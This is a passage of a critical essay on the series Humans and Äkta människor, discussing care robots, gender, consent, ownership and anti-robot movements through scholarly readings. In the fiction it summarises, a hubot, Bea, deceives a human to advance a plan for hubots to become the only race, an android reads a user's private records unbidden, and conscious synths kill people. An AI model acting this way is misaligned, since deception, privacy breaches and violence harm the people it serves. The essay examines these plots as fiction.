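Kiczkowski uses this scene to distinguish efficient care from the care a person wants. Vera is much better than Odi at everything measurable, but Lennart has lost the power to decide what happens in his kitchen or to his body. The article cites four rights that the robotics researchers Aldinhas and Sequeira want robots for the elderly to respect. Vera violates the first two, the freedom to make one's own choices and privacy. The other two are real contact with other people and the right to love and be loved.

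In the British version, the state intervenes in Millican's care. After Odi injures a woman in the supermarket, the police order Millican to have him recycled. A caseworker then arrives with the "good news" that Millican qualifies for an upgrade. Millican says he is happy with the synth he has. The caseworker replies that Millican has memory loss and tremors, that the law requires Odi's removal, and that he will get a new synth whether he likes it or not, since the health service has not ordered half a million of them for fun. Kiczkowski contrasts this public service, which decides which robot Millican needs and monitors him through it, with the Swedish version's focus on what a family owes an ageing parent. There, Inger suggests taking Lennart in but never does, and has to live with her guilt.

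Millican has a further reason to hide Odi. Since his stroke, he has lost many of his memories of his dead wife, Mary, but Odi still has fragments of them. Recycling Odi would destroy these memories, and no upgrade could replace them. Odi also wears a Christmas jumper that Mary knitted for him. Millican looks after Odi much as a father would, coaxing him through his faults and worrying about what will become of him. This care distinguishes his attachment to Odi from the attachment a widower might have to a box of photographs.

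Hellstrand and her co-authors take Odi to represent care as companionship and Anita to represent care as servitude. In their view Vera, the supposedly perfect carer, fails, while Odi's faults are part of what makes him good company. This reading fits the scenes at home better than it fits what happens when Lennart, drunk, runs off with Odi on a supposed fishing trip. Odi crashes the car and has to go into hiding to escape the recycling centre. Lennart, back in bed and grieving, has a heart attack, and Vera keeps him alive with immediate CPR, though a second heart attack later kills him. Lennart would have been happier living with Odi, but he may well have died sooner. His wish for coffee and company still deserves weight because he was an adult risking his own life, although on the road he was also risking other people's.

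### DeFalco's argument that good care need not be human

In *Body & Society*, DeFalco uses Lennart's story to question the assumption that a machine's care must be inferior to a human's. She starts from the ethics of care, a branch of feminist philosophy that treats dependence on others as a normal part of life, whereas older moral theories tended to start from independent adults. She accepts this view but finds that care ethicists nearly always assume the carer is human. Other writers reason in a circle, since they define real care as what humans give and then fault robots for not being human.

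DeFalco points out that people praise human care as priceless but pay very little for it, and that it falls mostly to women, immigrants and people of colour. She thinks this low standing is why care looks like a suitable job for robots. She also argues that nobody lives on human help alone, because people depend on animals, microbes, tools and machines too. Her "posthuman care" would start from this whole network. She wants robots to add to human care rather than replace it.

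In *Äkta människor*, DeFalco finds mostly examples of how things go wrong. At the recycling centre, a conveyor belt carries humanlike bodies towards a compactor as if they were rubbish. Lennart, mourning Odi, lies in bed with a book called *Image Matters for Men*. She takes the book as a sign that the writers present his frailty as a failure of manhood. They invite pity for a man bullied by a nurse, and pay little attention to the arrangements that left him alone with a machine when he was old and ill. On her reading, the hubots leave care unchanged and take over the low status of the people who did the work before them.

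Critics of care robots worry that they will cut old people off from human contact and make people with disabilities, especially dementia, even less visible. Kiczkowski reports that Robert and Linda Sparrow go further. They think robot care shows a serious lack of respect because it treats an old person as a problem to solve rather than as somebody who wants company. Amanda Sharkey is less critical and thinks robots could also help people stay in touch, for instance by video call.

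DeFalco replies that the danger lies in societies that treat care as a private arrangement between individuals, and that robots only make this visible. As long as societies treat care this way, robots will look like an easy answer. She is probably right about where the trouble begins, since Lennart was lonely before Vera came. But the objection was about what societies would do with the robots, and it still stands. Even if robots do not cause neglect, they could make it cheaper and harder to notice. Inger can leave her father at home with an easier mind because Vera is there, and a health service with half a million synths to hand out has less reason to pay people to visit.

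Her theory also leaves rather open how to tell good care from bad once "human" is no longer the standard. The best test in her article comes from a passage she quotes by Patricia Benner and colleagues, who argue that caring depends on what the carer does "and how you receive or respond to it". Benner's group had only humans in mind, but the test doesn't require a human carer, and Odi passes it, though Vera usually doesn't.

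One could object that the test is too easy, because a lonely person may respond warmly to a machine that only imitates affection. Critics also often accuse care robots of deceiving people. But Millican is a former synth designer who knows better than almost anyone what Odi is. Nobody has deceived him, and he wants Odi anyway. His attachment doesn't show that Odi cares about him, only that a person can value a robot's company while understanding what it is. A caseworker who ignores this deprives him of something he values, whether or not Odi feels anything.

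### Women's work in a robot's body

Kiczkowski focuses mainly on who the carers look like. Women have traditionally looked after the old and the young, in families and for wages, and the robots that replace them in both series keep the job's associations. The advertisement that opens *Äkta människor* praises hubots for the qualities employers look for in staff, along with youth, beauty and kindness. Anita is pretty, gentle and helpful. Vera is another stereotype, the fat, bossy old nurse. Even the uniforms stay the same. Kiczkowski finds the replacement of people by robots most noticeable in roles that traditionally belonged to women. A family could therefore free a woman from housework while still teaching its children that women are meant to do it.

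The article also compares the fiction with care robots that engineers have built, which resemble the fictional ones less closely. The robots from two European projects, CompanionAble and GiraffPlus, move on wheels and have a screen in place of a face. One is called Hector. Two other robots, in the Netherlands and Finland, are both called Rose, which suggests a female carer, but a screen on wheels does not look like a nurse. Kiczkowski's broader claim, that designers build in ideas about old age as well as about women, is better supported. The publicity pictures show old people laughing beside their robots whatever illness they have. She wants designers to consider gender and the wishes of old people from the planning stage, before current habits become part of the products.

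Odi is the exception among the carers because he is a young man, and scholars disagree about him. Hellstrand and colleagues think he upsets the idea that care is naturally feminine, since Lennart is most comfortable with another man. They add that his youth and his faults make him resemble an unskilled temporary worker, whom families do not quite trust. DeFalco points out that Odi defers to Lennart's authority and Vera does not. Any lesson about good care therefore depends on why Lennart prefers Odi. He has a fair complaint against Vera if he likes Odi for listening. But if he likes Odi for never contradicting him, part of what he misses is being obeyed, and a human nurse who cared about his heart would have annoyed him too. The coffee scene supports both readings.

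### The comparison with paid help

Real families who can afford it already pay somebody else to do what Anita does. An essay on Portside quotes the economist Alison Wolf, who wrote in *The XX Factor* (2013) that without "the new servant classes, elite women's employment would splutter and stall". A *New York Times* reviewer of the book added that the women's husbands rely on these servants just as much. According to the essay, the United States has nearly a million maids and housekeepers, not counting many who work for cash. In a 2012 survey by the National Domestic Workers Alliance, about a quarter earned less than their state's minimum wage, and 91 per cent said they had not complained about their conditions for fear of losing the job.

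Nannies and au pairs have also become more common in well-off Swedish homes since a tax deduction for household services was introduced in 2007. In *Precarious Care Labor*, Anving and Eldén (2016) find that contradictory rules leave au pairs in Sweden unsure of their position at work. Anita's position in the Engman house is even more ambiguous, because the family welcomes her almost as one of its own while she works for them all day.

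The comparison with a nanny explains much of Inger's and Laura's discomfort. A mother who hires a nanny may also wonder whether her child loves someone else more, and feel ashamed of buying another woman's time to save her own. Mia, like many nannies, has a family of her own elsewhere.

The comparison with domestic workers works less well for money. According to Portside, only the upper middle class seem able to buy a synth, just as only they can hire a housekeeper. But Hellstrand and her co-authors observe that in *Äkta människor* both middle-class and working-class families own hubots. People who could never have employed a servant now have one, and Roger has a hubot at home even though he loses his job to hubots. A domestic worker also earns wages and can, at least in theory, resign. Anita can do neither, which is why several critics prefer Mattie's word.

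### Whether the robots are slaves

The word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour. DeFalco quotes the scholar Despina Kakoudaki, who holds that robots are "designed to be servants, workers, or slaves" and so occupy that position by default. In both series, people buy the robots, upgrade them and sell them on, as Junkee puts it, like phones, computers or cars. The robots are built to obey, and The A.V. Club describes Mia's story as that of a woman whose captors sold her into "high-tech slavery".

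Calling Mia a slave is hardly a metaphor, because she is conscious, she had a life of her own, and the Hawkinses own her. Joe and Laura Hawkins don't know she is conscious, which may excuse them but doesn't make her any freer. Portside blurs this point in saying that synth slavery "isn't a problem as long as you believe they aren't sentient", since an owner's beliefs affect how much we should blame the owner, not whether the synth is a slave.

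The comparison with slavery is much harder to apply to ordinary robots. Slavery wrongs a person, who could have done something else with her life and minds that she cannot, but an ordinary robot minds nothing. Campbell asks in Junkee whether treating robots as less than human because they are not organic is any more arbitrary than doing so because of race or sex. For Mia, the answer is surely no. But an ordinary synth, unlike enslaved people, has no experiences to disregard, so it differs from its owner in more than its materials.

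The reading can still apply, more weakly, to ordinary robots as a remark about their owners. DeFalco describes hubot labour as a form of exploitation that lets buyers have devotion and comfort on demand without feeling guilty about who provides it. People who get used to this might start to expect it from humans as well. Neither series proves that they would, and Lennart, who lives with a robot built to serve him, ends up risking a good deal for it.

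The Engmans are less consistent. After Lennart's death they no longer need Vera, and she ends up as a target at Hub Battle Land, even though by then they have lived with Mimi and know that a hubot can be conscious. If Vera feels nothing, they have wronged nobody, but this is still a strange way to treat the carer who once restarted Lennart's heart.

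## Sex, consent and ownership

Synths leave the factory able to have sex. When Joe Hawkins buys Anita, the salesman hints that she has adult functions, and Joe takes home the code that activates them. Nobody asks for Anita's consent, though her software restricts who may touch her. In the second episode, Toby tries to grope her while she charges at night. She warns him that she must report inappropriate contact by a secondary user to her primary user, and he stops. The rule doesn't protect her from Joe, who is her primary user and the only person allowed to touch her sexually.

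### Joe and Anita

In the fourth episode, Joe suspects that Laura is having an affair. He has overheard the name Tom, and he doesn't believe that she is leaving for a last-minute work meeting. According to Metawitches' *Humans Season 1 Episode 4 Recap* (2018), Joe gets Anita to track Laura's car to a street and look up who lives there. She finds three men named Tom, and Joe sets off to find Laura. Anita asks him not to go. When he ignores her, she reads out Laura's private phone records to prove that the meeting is real.

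Joe stays at home and finds Anita looking at her own instruction booklet. He takes it from her and finds the card for the adult functions. She has to touch him while he reads out the passwords. He asks whether she feels passion, and she replies, according to Queer Horror Movies, that it is only a simulation. When he asks what happens next, she tells him that anything he wants can happen. He has sex with her on the couch and switches the mode off as soon as he finishes. He then orders her to delete the record and tell no one, and sends her to clean up.

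Joe can't hide for long that he activated Anita's adult mode. In the next episode he tries to recycle her, and Mattie drives off with her just in time. While searching the logs for older files that might belong to Mia, Mattie finds that somebody has activated the adult mode and assumes it was Toby. According to The Geekiary's *Humans 1×05 Review*, Toby realises it must have been their father but confesses anyway to save his parents' marriage. At first Joe doesn't correct him and only offers to talk about it in the morning. Toby then admits that he lied, and Joe tells Laura the truth. They quarrel, and Joe compares Anita to a sex toy and brings up Tom. Laura tells him to leave, and he leaves in a taxi.

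Joe believed he had used a household machine for one of its advertised purposes, but Mia was underneath the Anita software. After she cried out to Mattie for help in the third episode, the review site Frame Rated suggested that she might have a form of locked-in syndrome, in which a patient is awake but cannot move or speak. If so, Mia was aware of what Joe was doing and could not refuse.

The episode only hints at how much Mia felt. Metawitches notes that Anita looks sad once the mode is off. Wächter (2024), in *Mehr als nur Frühstück ans Bett*, an article on *Humans* in the *Open Gender Journal*, points to a close-up of her blank, upturned eyes during the act and another of her face afterwards, with music that suggests the experience has stayed with her. But consent doesn't depend on how much she felt. Whether or not Mia was awake, Joe had sex with the body of a person who had not consented,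 and Metawitches calls this rape.

How far Joe is to blame is a separate question. He didn't know that Anita was conscious, and he had less to go on than his wife and daughter. Earlier in the episode, Mattie had told Laura about the cry for help. Laura then asked Anita whether she ever gets scared, and Anita answered that she thinks everyone does. Nothing suggests that either of them told Joe. But he had just watched Anita plead with him and break a rule on her own initiative, and he didn't hesitate. His order to keep quiet is weak evidence that he suspected anything, because he was afraid of what Laura would think and would have wanted to hide it from her anyway.

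Before Mia comes back, the family condemns Joe for having sex with Anita. Laura bases her objection on Anita's place in the household, and Joe can't understand why everyone is so angry. Frame Rated calls him too logical, but his logic isn't bad. If Anita had been an ordinary synth, he could have wronged only Laura and the children, and couples disagree about whether using a sex toy counts as cheating. The Geekiary takes his shame as a sign that he thinks he hurt Anita, but he could be ashamed only of deceiving Laura.

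Queer Horror Movies asks why viewers feel so uncomfortable if nothing in the scene is "real". Most likely, they are uncomfortable because they heard Mia call for help an episode earlier, so their discomfort is poor evidence of how they would judge sex with a robot they knew was not conscious.

### Niska's client and the party

Niska's clients make the same mistake as Joe, and she kills one of them. Leo has hidden her in a synth brothel, where she has to pass for an ordinary machine. He advised her to switch off her pain, but she refused because she thinks she is meant to feel. In the second episode, a client tells her to act young and frightened. When she won't, he becomes aggressive and insists that she belongs to him for the next hour. Niska strangles him. The door opens only to a human hand, so she opens it with his. On her way out, she holds a knife to the madam's throat and tells her,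 "Everything your men do to us, they want to do to you," a line quoted in Martell's *‘Humans’ Thinks About Gender, Power, and Technology*.

Joe never heard Mia refuse because the software installed over her mind made refusal impossible. Niska's client heard her refuse and took it for a fault in something he had paid for. David Elster has less excuse than either man, because he also used Niska for sex and had written the program that let her feel.

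Martell finds it hard not to be thrilled by Niska's escape, but also asks about the other synths in the building. One question is whether it would be wrong to lock up sex robots that feel nothing. Another is whether such robots would free women from violence if men acted out their fantasies on machines instead.

On the night Joe activates Anita, Mattie attends a party where a boy named Kyle wants to see the breasts of the host's synth. The synth warns him that she has to report inappropriate touching by minors, so he turns her off and gets ready to carry her upstairs. Mattie asks him whether he thinks it normal to rape an unconscious woman. He says the synth isn't a real woman. Mattie asks why, in that case, he wants to have sex with her. He says he fancies something factory-fresh, and Mattie slaps him.

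Metawitches accuses Mattie of hypocrisy because she had earlier wrecked a synth at her school by hacking it. But Mattie would have hacked that synth whatever it looked like, whereas Kyle is interested in the one at the party only because it looks like a woman. Nobody at the party has any reason to think that the synth can suffer, so Mattie is objecting to Kyle's attitude to women.

### Wächter on objects and responsibility

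Wächter makes much the same point about the whole series. Her title, "more than just breakfast in bed", comes from the advertisement for a mechanical maid in the opening credits. She thinks *Humans* at first seems to share the fantasy of a sexy, obliging servant and then exposes it. In Anita's case, the fantasy includes the stereotype of the submissive Asian woman. In her account, treating women as objects and making objects look like women reinforce each other. Kyle and his friends, for example, are using a synth to practise ignoring what a partner wants. Wächter compares Anita to Samantha, a real sex robot whose maker advertises three modes, "family", "romance" and "sexy". She thinks buyers mainly want to control when each mode is on.

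Wächter then borrows the critic Thomas Docherty's distinction between accountability and responsibility. People who obey the law cannot be held accountable, however much harm they help to cause, but they can still be responsible for it. Joe is a good example, because he used a legal product as the manufacturer intended. Responsibility in Wächter's sense requires people to look at others and respond to what they see, and in *Humans* mostly women do so. Mattie and Laura both investigate Anita's strange behaviour when they could have ignored it. At the end of the third series, the police arrest Laura for publishing the government's plan to destroy the synths. Sophie asks when her mother is coming home, as she did in the first episode, and this time Mattie tells her that Laura did the right thing. Wächter sees this as a move from blaming one mother for neglecting her kitchen to imagining care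 as something the whole of society shares.

She doesn't think the series carries this through. Synths earn acceptance only by turning out to be like humans, and even after they wake, the shape of their bodies determines their gender. The writers also ignore the raw materials and electricity that millions of synths would need. She argues that the writers implicitly endorse making synths by calling for their full acceptance.

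Russell Belk, whom Wächter cites as an opponent, poses the most serious challenge to her reading. He argues that society needs sex robots to the extent that they can replace human sex workers, especially the many whom traffickers exploit. Wächter answers that men who get used to such robots may come to treat women the same way. She may be right, but a scripted party scene can't confirm how real men behave. Niska's line to the madam is also weak evidence, because most of the men she has met were clients in a brothel. If Belk is right about the effect of sex robots, a brothel of unfeeling synths could spare many people from sex work, and the wrong done to Niska would be putting a conscious synth there.

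Her complaint about likeness to humans also seems misplaced when it comes to sex. Consent matters because the other party can mind what happens. Mia shares this capacity with humans, but a being quite unlike a human could also have it, and the same argument in *Humans* would protect that being too.

### Therese and Rick, Jill and Simon

Therese wants a lover, but her hubot trainer, Rick, can't be one until Leo illegally modifies him. She also treats Rick as her partner in public, and joins a lawsuit against a nightclub that turns hubots away. But the modified Rick is also wilful, and she later sells him.

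A woman can leave a difficult man, but Therese can also sell Rick, who has no say in where he goes. If he feels nothing, she has only got rid of a machine that the modification made unreliable. If he does feel, she let a stranger alter his mind and body for sex without asking him, then sold him after he had started to behave as if he might have his own view of what was done to him. She seems to have wanted a man who was free enough to desire her but not free enough to cause trouble, which the home-brewers' modifications don't provide.

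Jill Drummond, the wife of the detective Pete, is clearer about what her synth is. Simon is there to help with her health. Pete snaps at her over breakfast, while Simon tries hard to please them both. When she tells Pete that he no longer makes her happy and asks him to leave, he blames Simon and turns violent, and Jill shouts that they have paid a deposit on him. Metawitches remarks that she is not the one who is confused about what Simon is. Pete treats Simon as a rival man, while Jill knows he is equipment and still finds him better company than her husband. If Simon is an ordinary synth, there is nobody whose consent she needs, but she also gets used to a companion who will never ask her for anything.

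### Tobias and the *Culture Unbound* article

Mimi belongs to Tobias Engman's parents, not to him. He has tried dating human girls and feels nothing for them, and his father takes him to a therapist. When his father picks him up afterwards, Tobias announces that he is transhumansexual, or THS, meaning he is attracted only to hubots. He calls it an orientation, like being left- or right-handed. His father says it might pass with time. In the dialogue that Hallqvist transcribed, Tobias gives himself the THS label, so it is not really a diagnosis.

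Hallqvist's study in *Culture Unbound* deals mainly with the second season of *Äkta människor*, along with scenes about transhumansexuality from the first. The material is 67 pages of transcribed dialogue and notes on how the characters look, dress and speak. Hallqvist finds several kinds of relationship, including people who have sex with hubots, hubots in prostitution and pornography, and platonic friendships, but concentrates on Tobias and Mimi. He identifies three ways in which the series gives meaning to transhumansexuality, which he calls failure of heterosexuality, authenticity and legal subjectivity.

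The scenes with the therapist and the father belong under failure, because both treat Tobias as a boy who ought to like human girls and somehow can't. Authenticity comes up when Matilda's colleague Betty doubts that he is really THS. She flirts with him while pretending to be a hubot, then laughs, and he slams his door. He later insists to Matilda that he was never attracted to a fake hubot. Betty's test doesn't work very well, since falling for her would prove both that he likes hubots and that he can't tell one from a human. Legal subjectivity comes up in the trial at the end of the season, where Tobias testifies that Mimi loves him and that nobody programmed her to.

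Hallqvist concludes that Tobias and Mimi's relationship could have challenged the assumption that people should desire humans of the opposite sex, but that the series mainly repeats it. Mimi wins recognition by resembling a woman who loves a man. According to Hallqvist, the trial even reveals that her mind is a digital copy of a human brain. Tobias may then simply have fallen in love with a girl, which puts his orientation in doubt just when society might have accepted it. Hallqvist compares this to wildlife films that explain animals through human gender roles and so make those roles look natural.

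This reading gives too little weight to what Mimi gains. While she is legally a machine, Tobias's desire for her is unconventional in the way Hallqvist values, but his family owns her and she can't easily refuse him. The legal status that makes them a more ordinary couple also lets her leave him, which seems worth the loss of a new sexual category. It is also hard to see what recognition Hallqvist would have accepted, since any argument for Mimi's rights has to rest on something she shares with those who already have them.

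### Ed and Mia, Pete and Karen

In the second series of *Humans*, Mia and the café owner Ed become lovers some time after he learns that she is a conscious synth. CelebMix describes them lying in bed and discussing whether she can feel pleasure. Joe had asked Anita nearly the same question and got an answer from her software, but Mia can speak for herself, and she has chosen Ed when she could refuse him.

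Ed then tries to sell Mia to Qualia. This doesn't mean he always thought of her as a thing. He can treat her in a way he couldn't treat a human girlfriend because a company is offering money and the law doesn't count her as a person. Her consent to the relationship was real, but it didn't protect her against a sale. VODzilla.co's *UK TV review* notes that after the Hawkinses restore her personality, the hurt makes her more likely to push humans away.

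In Pete and Karen's relationship, the human is the one who at first doesn't know what his partner is. Pete still hates synths when he leaves Jill's house for Karen's couch, unaware that Karen, his colleague, is one. Behind her locked bedroom door, Karen pulls a balloon full of the day's food and drink out of her throat. By the second series he knows she is a synth, and they live and argue as a couple. Nobody owns Karen, and Pete has no code that would make her agree with him. Theirs is probably the most equal of these relationships, although knowing her secret gives Pete a power over her that she doesn't have over him.

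Metawitches raises the problem that somebody might rape a human and then claim to have taken her for a synth. In the second series, a person could easily make that mistake about the synthie Renie. She gives Toby her own adult-mode packet, with a code for him to read, which VODzilla.co takes as a metaphor for a teenager's first attempts at sex. Toby once reached for Anita while she was charging, but Renie is able to invite him and does. He wants her to talk to him as herself, and when she won't, he turns her down.

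## Backlash, lost jobs and the comparison with immigrants

In *Äkta människor*, Therese leaves Roger, and in *Humans*, Jill throws Pete out. Both men blame the robot in the house, and both go to hear speakers from an anti-robot movement. Roger helps to plant a bomb, while Pete later falls in love with a synth and turns away from the movement.

### Roger and Real Humans

Roger lives next door to the Engmans with Therese and her son, Kevin. In the first episode of *Äkta människor*, hubots are arriving at the warehouse where he works, and they eventually do every job there except management. At home, Therese spends more time with Rick than with him. In the second episode, Roger hits her during an argument, and she packs at once and leaves with Kevin. He later tracks her down at her new flat and hits her again.

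Hellstrand and colleagues quote an earlier review in which one of them, Koistinen, writes that the hubots "seem to infiltrate every field in Roger's life". It looks that way to Roger, but he has lost only his job to them. Rick may have made him jealous, but Therese leaves because Roger hits her.

Real Humans offers Roger one explanation for both losses. At his first meeting he gets to know Malte, an activist with a stash of weapons, and Bea, who says she shares their views. Malte and Roger then plant a bomb at Hub-Market, the shop where Jonas Boberg sells hubots. The bomb severely burns Jonas and destroys Max, the handyman hubot who came there with Leo. Malte rings the media and claims the attack for the "Real Humans Liberation Front".

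The choice of target makes some sense, because hubots have no say in where they work and the people who buy and sell them are more to blame for Roger's lost job. But the bombing doesn't restore anyone's job, and Malte soon grows unstable and threatens Roger and Bea with a gun. After his mother alerts the authorities, he hides in a cellar, where Niska murders him.

Bea is a free hubot who has been using the Real Humans movement all along. She wins Roger's trust by pretending to have feelings for him and to have left an abusive partner, although Roger himself beats his wife. Later she tells him that hubots will be immortal and in time the only race, and invites him to join them. Real Humans exists because people fear this, but its members fail to notice that one of them is a hubot who wants it. Roger is helping Bea again by the end of the second season, so he may have needed somebody to belong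 with more than he needed a cause.

### Kevin, Eva and Hub Battle Land

In the second season Roger, who lost an earlier job to hubots, is out of work and answers an advertisement from Hub Battle Land, where customers shoot hubots. The owner is Jonas, whom Roger helped to burn. Roger now makes his living from a business that needs a steady supply of hubots.

Kevin, a teenager with no job to lose, has a different reason for hating hubots. He is disgusted to see his mother, Therese, fussing over a despondent Rick, and he goes back to Roger. Therese sells Rick to get Kevin back. But by the second season Kevin is deeply involved in the Real Humans movement, partly because he likes a girl in the group. Therese wants to move to the Netherlands, where people are more liberal about hubots, and visits him at the movement's youth camp to persuade him to come. In the last episode he and other young members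 set out to destroy the hubots at Hub Battle Land, and Rick, now armed, defends the place.

The raid is strange because customers at Hub Battle Land already destroy hubots every day, shooting them for fun. Kevin wants to destroy them on principle, but the effect on the hubots is much the same.

Eva has the best reason of anyone in the movement to fear hubots. She is the wife of the pastor who hid the fugitives in the first season. When she tried to call the police, Niska threatened to kill her, and she ran away in terror. In the second season she works for Real Humans. By then Bea has destroyed Niska, but Eva's new colleagues want to get rid of all hubots.

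### Pete and the smash clubs

Pete's wife, Jill, is disabled and has come to depend on Simon more than on him. In the fifth episode of *Humans*, soon after moving out, Pete goes to a rally of the British movement We Are People, where a man says that synths make humans redundant. Pete still has his job as a detective, but the speech must sound to him like a description of his home.

In the next episode Jill starts having sex with Simon and rings Pete when Simon won't stop. Pete rescues her by destroying Simon and offers to pay for a replacement. She tells him to leave anyway. Pete now has good reason to distrust synths, because even an ordinary one with its safety rules in place has proved dangerous. But the same evening Karen tells him that she is a synth. In the second series he puts himself in danger to investigate child synths because he believes they may be conscious. A conscious synth,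 Hester, kills him while he is trying to talk her out of murdering a hostage.

Viewers learn less about the people who go to smash clubs, where customers savagely beat synths for entertainment and the synths don't fight back. Niska finds one of these clubs in the fourth episode and attacks the customers. When the television news shows the footage, the public sees a synth assaulting people.

Wrong Questions' *A Political History of the Future* (2018) points out that synths in *Humans*, though strong and quick, often seem more fragile than people and die of beatings a person might survive. The review suggests that this fits a household appliance owners expect to replace every few years. It also praises the series for using violence only to horrify, so the sight of a damaged synth reminds viewers how much danger the conscious ones are in.

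If ordinary synths feel nothing, smash clubs usually hurt nobody, but Mia, who is conscious, could easily have ended up in one instead of a showroom. After Day Zero, a synth that the code has made conscious can feel it when a customer beats it.

### Joe and the synth-free town

Joe Hawkins hardly minds synths until the second series, when his employer makes him redundant and gives his job to one. He then learns that the decision came out of correspondence between synths. No person had considered his case, so unlike Roger, he has no manager to be angry with.

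At the end of the second series he suggests that he and Laura separate to give the children time away from synths. By the third he has moved to Waltringham, a village that has voted to be synth-free, and works as a greengrocer. According to Den of Geek's *Humans Season 3 Episode 1 Review*, he blames synths for taking his job and endangering his family, says they "messed up his youngest", and wants to go back to the time before they came. The reviewer calls this an emotional response that can't last.

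Tom Goodman-Hill, who plays Joe, described him at the press launch as an "apolitical beast" who thinks only about what is good for his children, according to Den of Geek's report. Joe believes he is just providing a second home. Goodman-Hill argued that moving to Waltringham is a political statement whether Joe means it or not.

Vincent said that Joe makes a convincing argument for the village, and up to a point he does. People can choose to live without an appliance, and banning ordinary synths doesn't wrong the synths. After Day Zero, though, the same ban keeps out conscious beings who have few other places to go. Joe finds this out when he recognises Karen, who is living in the village as a human with the child synth Sam. He grows fond of them and helps Sam pass as a human boy. He makes an exception for these two because he knows them, as Pete did for Karen, but mostly keeps his view of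 synths in general.

### Grief and the growth of We Are People

Day Zero gives thousands of families a reason to hate synths that has nothing to do with work or marriage. In GamesRadar's *Humans season 3 promises big changes and a big body count*, Brackley says that a large part of humanity blames the synths for that day's deaths. He thinks the synths are "not directly at fault" but "ultimately responsible". This seems backwards, because the synths' awakening did cause many of the deaths, but they had no choice about waking. Only the synths who killed somebody in anger that day are responsible, and only for those killings.

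Neil Sommer, a scientist on the commission that will decide the synths' future, lost his baby on Day Zero. In AMC's *HUMANS Q&A*, Vincent describes him as charming and extremely ambivalent about synths. He sleeps with Laura while helping to plan the synths' destruction. A new job or a better marriage would not cure hatred like his, because neither would bring back his baby.

We Are People, led by Claudia Nowak, uses both the grief and the unemployment. At the launch of the third series, journalists found a flyer on every seat with a picture of a synth street cleaner and the question "Has A.I. stolen your job?" The back had a call to join the movement, a message from Nowak and a warning about machines that hold children's lives in their hands. BBC's *How Channel 4's Humans was 'relevant in advance'* notes that in the first episode a homeless man holds a sign that reads "Synth took job", and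 schoolchildren learn that green-eyed synths are dangerous and orange-eyed ones are safe.

Brackley explained to AMC that the synths who woke up wouldn't necessarily want to keep their old jobs, so the world economy would crash for a while until scientists developed a model that couldn't wake. These orange-eyed synths now do the work. The flyer's accusation is by this time wrong about most green-eyed synths, who live in closed settlements and don't compete with anyone for jobs. Vincent compared the new model to the better phone a company brings out after an earlier one starts blowing up in people's hands, because synths are far too convenient to give up. The best chance to return jobs such as street cleaning to humans came the day after Day Zero, and the country didn't take it.

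Max and his partner, Flash (unrelated to the Swedish hubot of the same name), founded one of the settlements, the Railyard, as a refuge. A year later more than five hundred synths live there behind barbed wire, short of supplies and subject to power cuts. In an interview with Channel 4, Gemma Chan called it a government-controlled area where conscious synths "have been put to live". When synth terrorists bomb a London bar that welcomes both humans and synths, a gang of humans kills Flash in revenge, although she had no part in the bombing. Armed police then raid the Railyard and make everyone kneel at gunpoint while they look for the bombers. In the last episode, the government leaves it to We Are People and similar groups to kill the synths that its own plan has missed.

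### Hellstrand, Koistinen and Orning on the Swedish series

Many reviewers have compared the robots to immigrants. Hellstrand and colleagues make this comparison in the most detail, in an article in the *Nordic Journal of Migration Research*. They use close reading to compare scenes and characters, mainly Odi and Anita, with debates about immigration, care work and citizenship in the Nordic countries. Following the literary scholar Lauren Berlant, they examine what the scenes imply about contemporary life without treating what happens to a character as equivalent to what happens to real people.

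The article's main term is "affective imaginaries", which are, roughly, shared pictures of a kind of person that come with feelings attached. Somebody who has never met an au pair may still have a picture of one that evokes pity, desire or suspicion. Such pictures pass from television to politics and back. The article draws on the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed's idea that feelings like fear stick to some bodies more than to others. It also takes the phrase "almost the same, but not quite" from the postcolonial theorist Homi Bhabha, who used it for colonial subjects. On this view, hubots disturb people because they are so close to human, and the most alarming hubot is one that nobody recognises as a hubot.

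Anita looks East Asian, and most of the other characters are white. Hellstrand and her co-authors connect her with three images of Asian women in the Nordic countries: the domestic worker, the sex worker and the woman who migrates to marry. They draw on research by Elisabeth Stubberud that places the au pair system in a history of servitude, colonialism and slavery. An au pair lives with a family that has power over her and may also find her exotic. The Engmans never use Anita's sexual functions, but the men of the family clearly find her attractive.

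In one scene, boys push Anita into the bushes and start to undress her. The camera shows this from the viewpoint of Tobias, who is in love with her. The article argues that the scene makes her count as human because a white man has feelings for her, and it calls this logic racist. It also reports Koistinen's observation that viewers already know that Anita is Mimi underneath and are uncomfortable on Mimi's behalf. Koistinen's point seems weightier to me, since Anita also asks the boys to stop.

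Odi fails as a carer and then at nearly everything else. After he loses Lennart, black-market dealers put him to work in a brothel and later at Hub Battle Land. In the brothel scenes he grins cheerfully in bondage gear, and the article objects that the comedy hides any violence he may have suffered, whereas similar treatment of Anita is meant to upset the audience. The article also interprets his failures as a kind of resistance to being programmed. This is hard to accept because Odi is only malfunctioning, and resistance requires wanting something else.

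The article names several real models for the movement. One is the Finns Party, whose former English name, the True Finns, sounds very like Real Humans. It also names the Sweden Democrats, the Danish party Hard Line and two groups outside parliament, Soldiers of Odin and the Nordic Resistance Movement. It likens the attacks on hubots to attacks on refugee centres, and sees in Roger the fear that immigrants will take Nordic women from Nordic men. *What Actually Is a Real Human?* (2014), a review written soon after the Sweden Democrats became the country's third-largest party, makes the same comparison and extends it to the two youth organisations. The reviewer's one complaint is that the young members' uniforms suggest skinheads, not all of whom are racists.

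The article's best evidence for comparing robots with immigrants comes from outside the series. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish government papers forecast a shortage of care workers. They propose using new technology and also recruiting more immigrants, men and people with only part of the training. Nordic policy therefore already includes both robots and immigrants as ways to fill the same shortage.

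The likeness between the movements is convincing too, but it is evidence only about the movements, not about the machines. People who talk about machines the way others talk about immigrants can be right or wrong about the machines for separate reasons. The article barely discusses the people whom free hubots kill, and it wrongly calls the similarity between hubots and immigrant workers "straightforward".

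### What the writers meant

Lundström has given the immigration reading only limited support. The review that compares Real Humans to the Sweden Democrats says he named the relationship between people and machines as his basic idea. The AFP interview published by The Local calls his plots metaphors for prejudice, minorities, immigration, slavery and relationships, but this is the reporter's description. The University of Sydney review interprets the hubots as migrants, other races and anyone whose life differs from one's own, a reading so broad that we can't learn much from it about immigration in particular.

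The British writers were more willing to talk politics. At the launch of the third series, one speaker said that it helps to discuss human troubles by transferring them to something invented. The BBC attributes the remark to Vincent, while Sci-Fi Bulletin attributes nearly the same words to Goodman-Hill. Vincent and Brackley both said their theme was division. They separated Joe and Laura to show a national conflict dividing one family, as happened during the Brexit referendum. They also wanted to be even-handed, so they included a synth terror cell as well as suffering synths.

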